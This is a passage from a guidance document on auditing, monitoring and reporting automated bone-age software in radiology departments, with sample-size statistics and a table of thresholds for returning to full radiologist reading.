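*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* recommends a limited trial before full use. In a bone-age trial, radiologists could keep rating every hand X-ray themselves and open the program's result afterwards.

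### A written rule for refusals and for disease

The department has to decide who receives the images that the program refuses and how quickly that person must deal with them. Who should receive an image depends on why the program refused it. Martin and colleagues report that milder image processing, and showing at least 3 cm of the radius, prevent nearly all refusals for sharpness or a missing radius, so those refusals should go to the radiographers. An image refused because the hand has too few usable bones should go to a radiologist, because the child may have a bone disorder.

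A monthly count can show whether images are getting lost. The number of hand radiographs should equal the number of bone ages issued plus the number of images that the program refused and someone has read. If the totals differ, an image has probably been lost between the X-ray machine, the program and the PACS. The American College of Radiology suggests treating repeated misrouting of children's examinations as a reason to stop using a tool.

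The rule must also state who looks for disease in the images that the program accepts. The college recommends that only doctors who could do the same work without AI use its output. It also advises against sending out or permanently storing results that such a doctor has not included in a report. Exception-only reading does not meet that standard. An endocrinologist who can rate hands might meet it for bone age, but not for the search for disease unless she is also trained in that.

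A department that still wants to leave most images unread could have a radiologist view every hand in which the program dropped three or more of the 21 tubular bones. In the RSNA images, that would have been at most 3.7 per cent of hands, or about 11 a year in a median department. This rule would have included the hands with missing or malformed fingers that Martin and colleagues show. But it would miss a mild dysplasia if the program accepted nearly all the bones. The hospital would also need an automatic way to pass on the bone count, since otherwise someone has to open the annotated image to see it.

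### Auditing a random sample

Radiology departments normally check quality by having a second reader look at images that a colleague has reported. Nash and colleagues point out that this check is lost when no radiologist writes a report. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the images the software handled alone. They would not rely on staff to flag errors, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

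The size of the sample determines what a clean result means. If the program makes a serious error in a share p of images, the chance that n random images contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to a department with 300 hand radiographs a year, the median in the BoneXpert survey. It allows three minutes to rate each hand and one minute to look for disease.

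| Images audited, with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Reading time | Time to collect the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 1 hour 20 minutes | Under a month |
| 60 | 5% | 4 hours | About 10 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 20 hours | 1 year |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 hours | 10 years |

To show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, the median department would have to read all 300 of its hand images for a year and find no errors, and it would save no time during that year. A single error would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent.

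A smaller audit can still be useful for the bone-age number. If a department had the Johannesburg rate of errors of more than 1.5 years, about 7 per cent, an audit of 60 hands would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding none. A department can therefore use an audit of 60 hands to check whether it has a problem on that scale.

The same audit is nearly useless for deciding whether it is safe to stop looking for disease. At the English review's rate of 0.6 per cent, there is about a 70 per cent chance that 60 random images would contain no unsuspected diagnosis, and about a 17 per cent chance that a full year's 300 images would contain none. A department that found none could easily mistake that for evidence that nobody needs to look.

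The auditor should rate each hand before seeing the program's number. A single human rating will sometimes be badly wrong too. If the errors assumed above follow a normal curve, about two of the 60 hands would differ from the program by more than 1.5 years through random error alone, most of it from the human rater. Two more people should then rate any hand with a gap that large, without seeing either number, much as Martin and colleagues did with their disputed cases.

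It is better to audit one in five hand radiographs as they arrive than to read 60 at the end of the year, because the audit can then still help a child whose radiograph shows disease. In Britain, auditing a sample would not replace the legal duty to evaluate every exposure.

### Pooling results

If 50 departments each audited 60 hands a year, they would have 3,000 between them and could bound the error rate at 0.1 per cent in one year instead of ten. They would have to use the same version of the program and agree on what counts as a serious error. Each would also have to check its own results, because the pooled rate could hide a problem in one department. If one department had Johannesburg's 7 per cent error rate and the others had no errors, the pool would contain only about four errors in 3,000.

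The American College of Radiology runs a registry that pools results for uses including bone age. The registry tracks equipment, protocols and software versions, and compares each site with similar ones, according to the college's *Assess-AI* page. Radiology Business' undated article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining.

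For bone age, however, the registry has a serious weakness. According to the American College of Radiology, it uses a language model to extract the findings from the radiologist's report and treats them as the correct answer. In AI rating with image check, the bone age in the report is usually the program's own number, so the report and the program will agree even if the number is wrong. If nobody writes a report, there is nothing to compare with the program's number. The registry could fairly assess bone-age software only if some radiologists rated hands independently and recorded their ratings.

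### Watching for change

A program that passed its test can perform worse months later. The Royal College of Radiologists lists software updates, different patients and variations in equipment and protocols as possible causes. Its guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, includes case studies on a software or scanner update and on misdiagnosis in children when a department used a tool outside its intended purpose.

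*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes watching signals that can be measured without knowing the right answer. These include whether the images and results stay stable over time, and how far the pattern of results has moved from the pattern when the hospital first installed the program. In the paper's example, a scanner had a software update in week 6, and the AI's results crossed the alarm threshold in week 7. The hospital paused the AI for that scanner in week 8, corrected the way it prepared the images and tested it again. By week 10 the results were back to normal.

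A bone-age department could track the average gap between bone age and calendar age in the same way. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 years among its patients. With 75 hands a quarter, the quarterly average has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √75, or 0.17 years. A shift of more than 0.35 years, about four months, would be unlikely to arise by chance. It might still have a harmless cause, such as a new clinic for early puberty, so someone would have to rate a few hands to find out. The average also can't reveal rare large errors, because a two-year error in one of the 75 hands moves it by only ten days.

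Counting overrides is easy, and it works for a tool whose results radiologists actually check. Awais and Rehman recommend recording overrides, as does the American College of Radiology, which also suggests considering whether to stop using a tool if overrides in children stay high. But most of the surveyed BoneXpert users open the image to look for disease and rarely or never override the tool's bone age. If an update made every bone age six months too high, they would probably override no more often than before.

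The override rate, meaning how often radiologists change the program's result, is zero when nobody looks at the image, however badly the program performs. A falling rate could mean that the program has improved or that radiologists have stopped checking. The rate is therefore useful only alongside the independent ratings from the random audit. Departments should also record calls from endocrinologists who think a bone age doesn't fit the child, though these will mostly concern results that look odd.

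### When to go back to full reading

Vara says its monitoring system for mammography, ATMON, tracks each site's operating point, which is in effect the score below which the software calls a mammogram normal. It also tracks changes in the mammography machines, system health, daily performance signals, and the site's cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram.

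This is the company's own account. Vara gives no figures for the limits and no example of a site that has gone back. A notified body assessed the product, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not said which one.

The cancer detection rate is probably too slow to be the main alarm. At PRAIM's rates, a site that screens 2,000 women a month would find about 13 cancers a month, and chance alone could move that figure anywhere between 6 and 20. The software would tag about 1,140 of the mammograms as normal, and about once every five months one of these would contain a cancer that radiologists could have found. If the software missed five times as many of these cancers, the site would lose roughly one a month, and it would take a long time to distinguish that loss from chance. ATMON's value therefore depends mainly on the faster signals, such as a new machine or a change in the software's scores,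 and on how tightly Vara has set the limits.

A bone-age department can write its own version. The American College of Radiology advises deciding beforehand who has the authority to switch a tool off, but leaves the exact limits to each department. The limits below are only an example, for a department that reads 300 hand X-rays a year and audits 60.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The raters confirm an audit error of more than 1.5 years | Radiologists rate every hand until someone finds the cause |
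| The audit finds an unsuspected disease in an image nobody had viewed | A radiologist looks at every image from then on |
| The average gap between bone age and calendar age shifts by more than 0.35 years in a quarter | Radiologists rate the next 20 hands independently |
| The program refuses six or more hands in a quarter, when two would be normal | Radiographers check positioning and image processing |
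| The supplier releases a new version | The department runs the original 60 test images again before using it |
| The department changes its X-ray machine or image processing | Radiologists rate 20 new hands, since the old test images can't show the effect |

Even with a limit of a single confirmed error, an audit of 60 hands would produce a false alarm only about once in 17 years if the true error rate is 0.1 per cent, as the Tübingen results suggest. The second row is much more likely to apply. At the rate in the English review, a department that had stopped looking would find an unsuspected diagnosis in its audit about once every three years, and by then it would probably have missed several others.

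### What the referrer should see

The endocrinologist needs the original radiograph beside the annotated copy so that she can see which bones the program left out. If the patient's record contains only the bone age, she can't check it against the image.

She also needs to know when the program rejects an image, because an empty result field could also mean a delay. The record should show that the program gave no bone age, the reason if there is one, and who will read the image.

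Nash and colleagues recommend labelling automatic reports as AI-generated and letting clinicians ask for a radiologist's review. They also want patients to know that a report is AI-generated and to be able to opt out. They cite a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists in which only 5 per cent of respondents endorsed autonomous AI. Parents may see a child's bone age in an online patient record before the doctor has explained it, so the American College of Radiology advises departments to check how results appear there.

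The label "AI-generated" is too vague for a bone age result, because a referrer could assume the AI had examined the whole image. A clearer label would be "Software calculated this bone age from 19 of 21 bones, using the female scale. It did not look for disease, and no one has reviewed this image."
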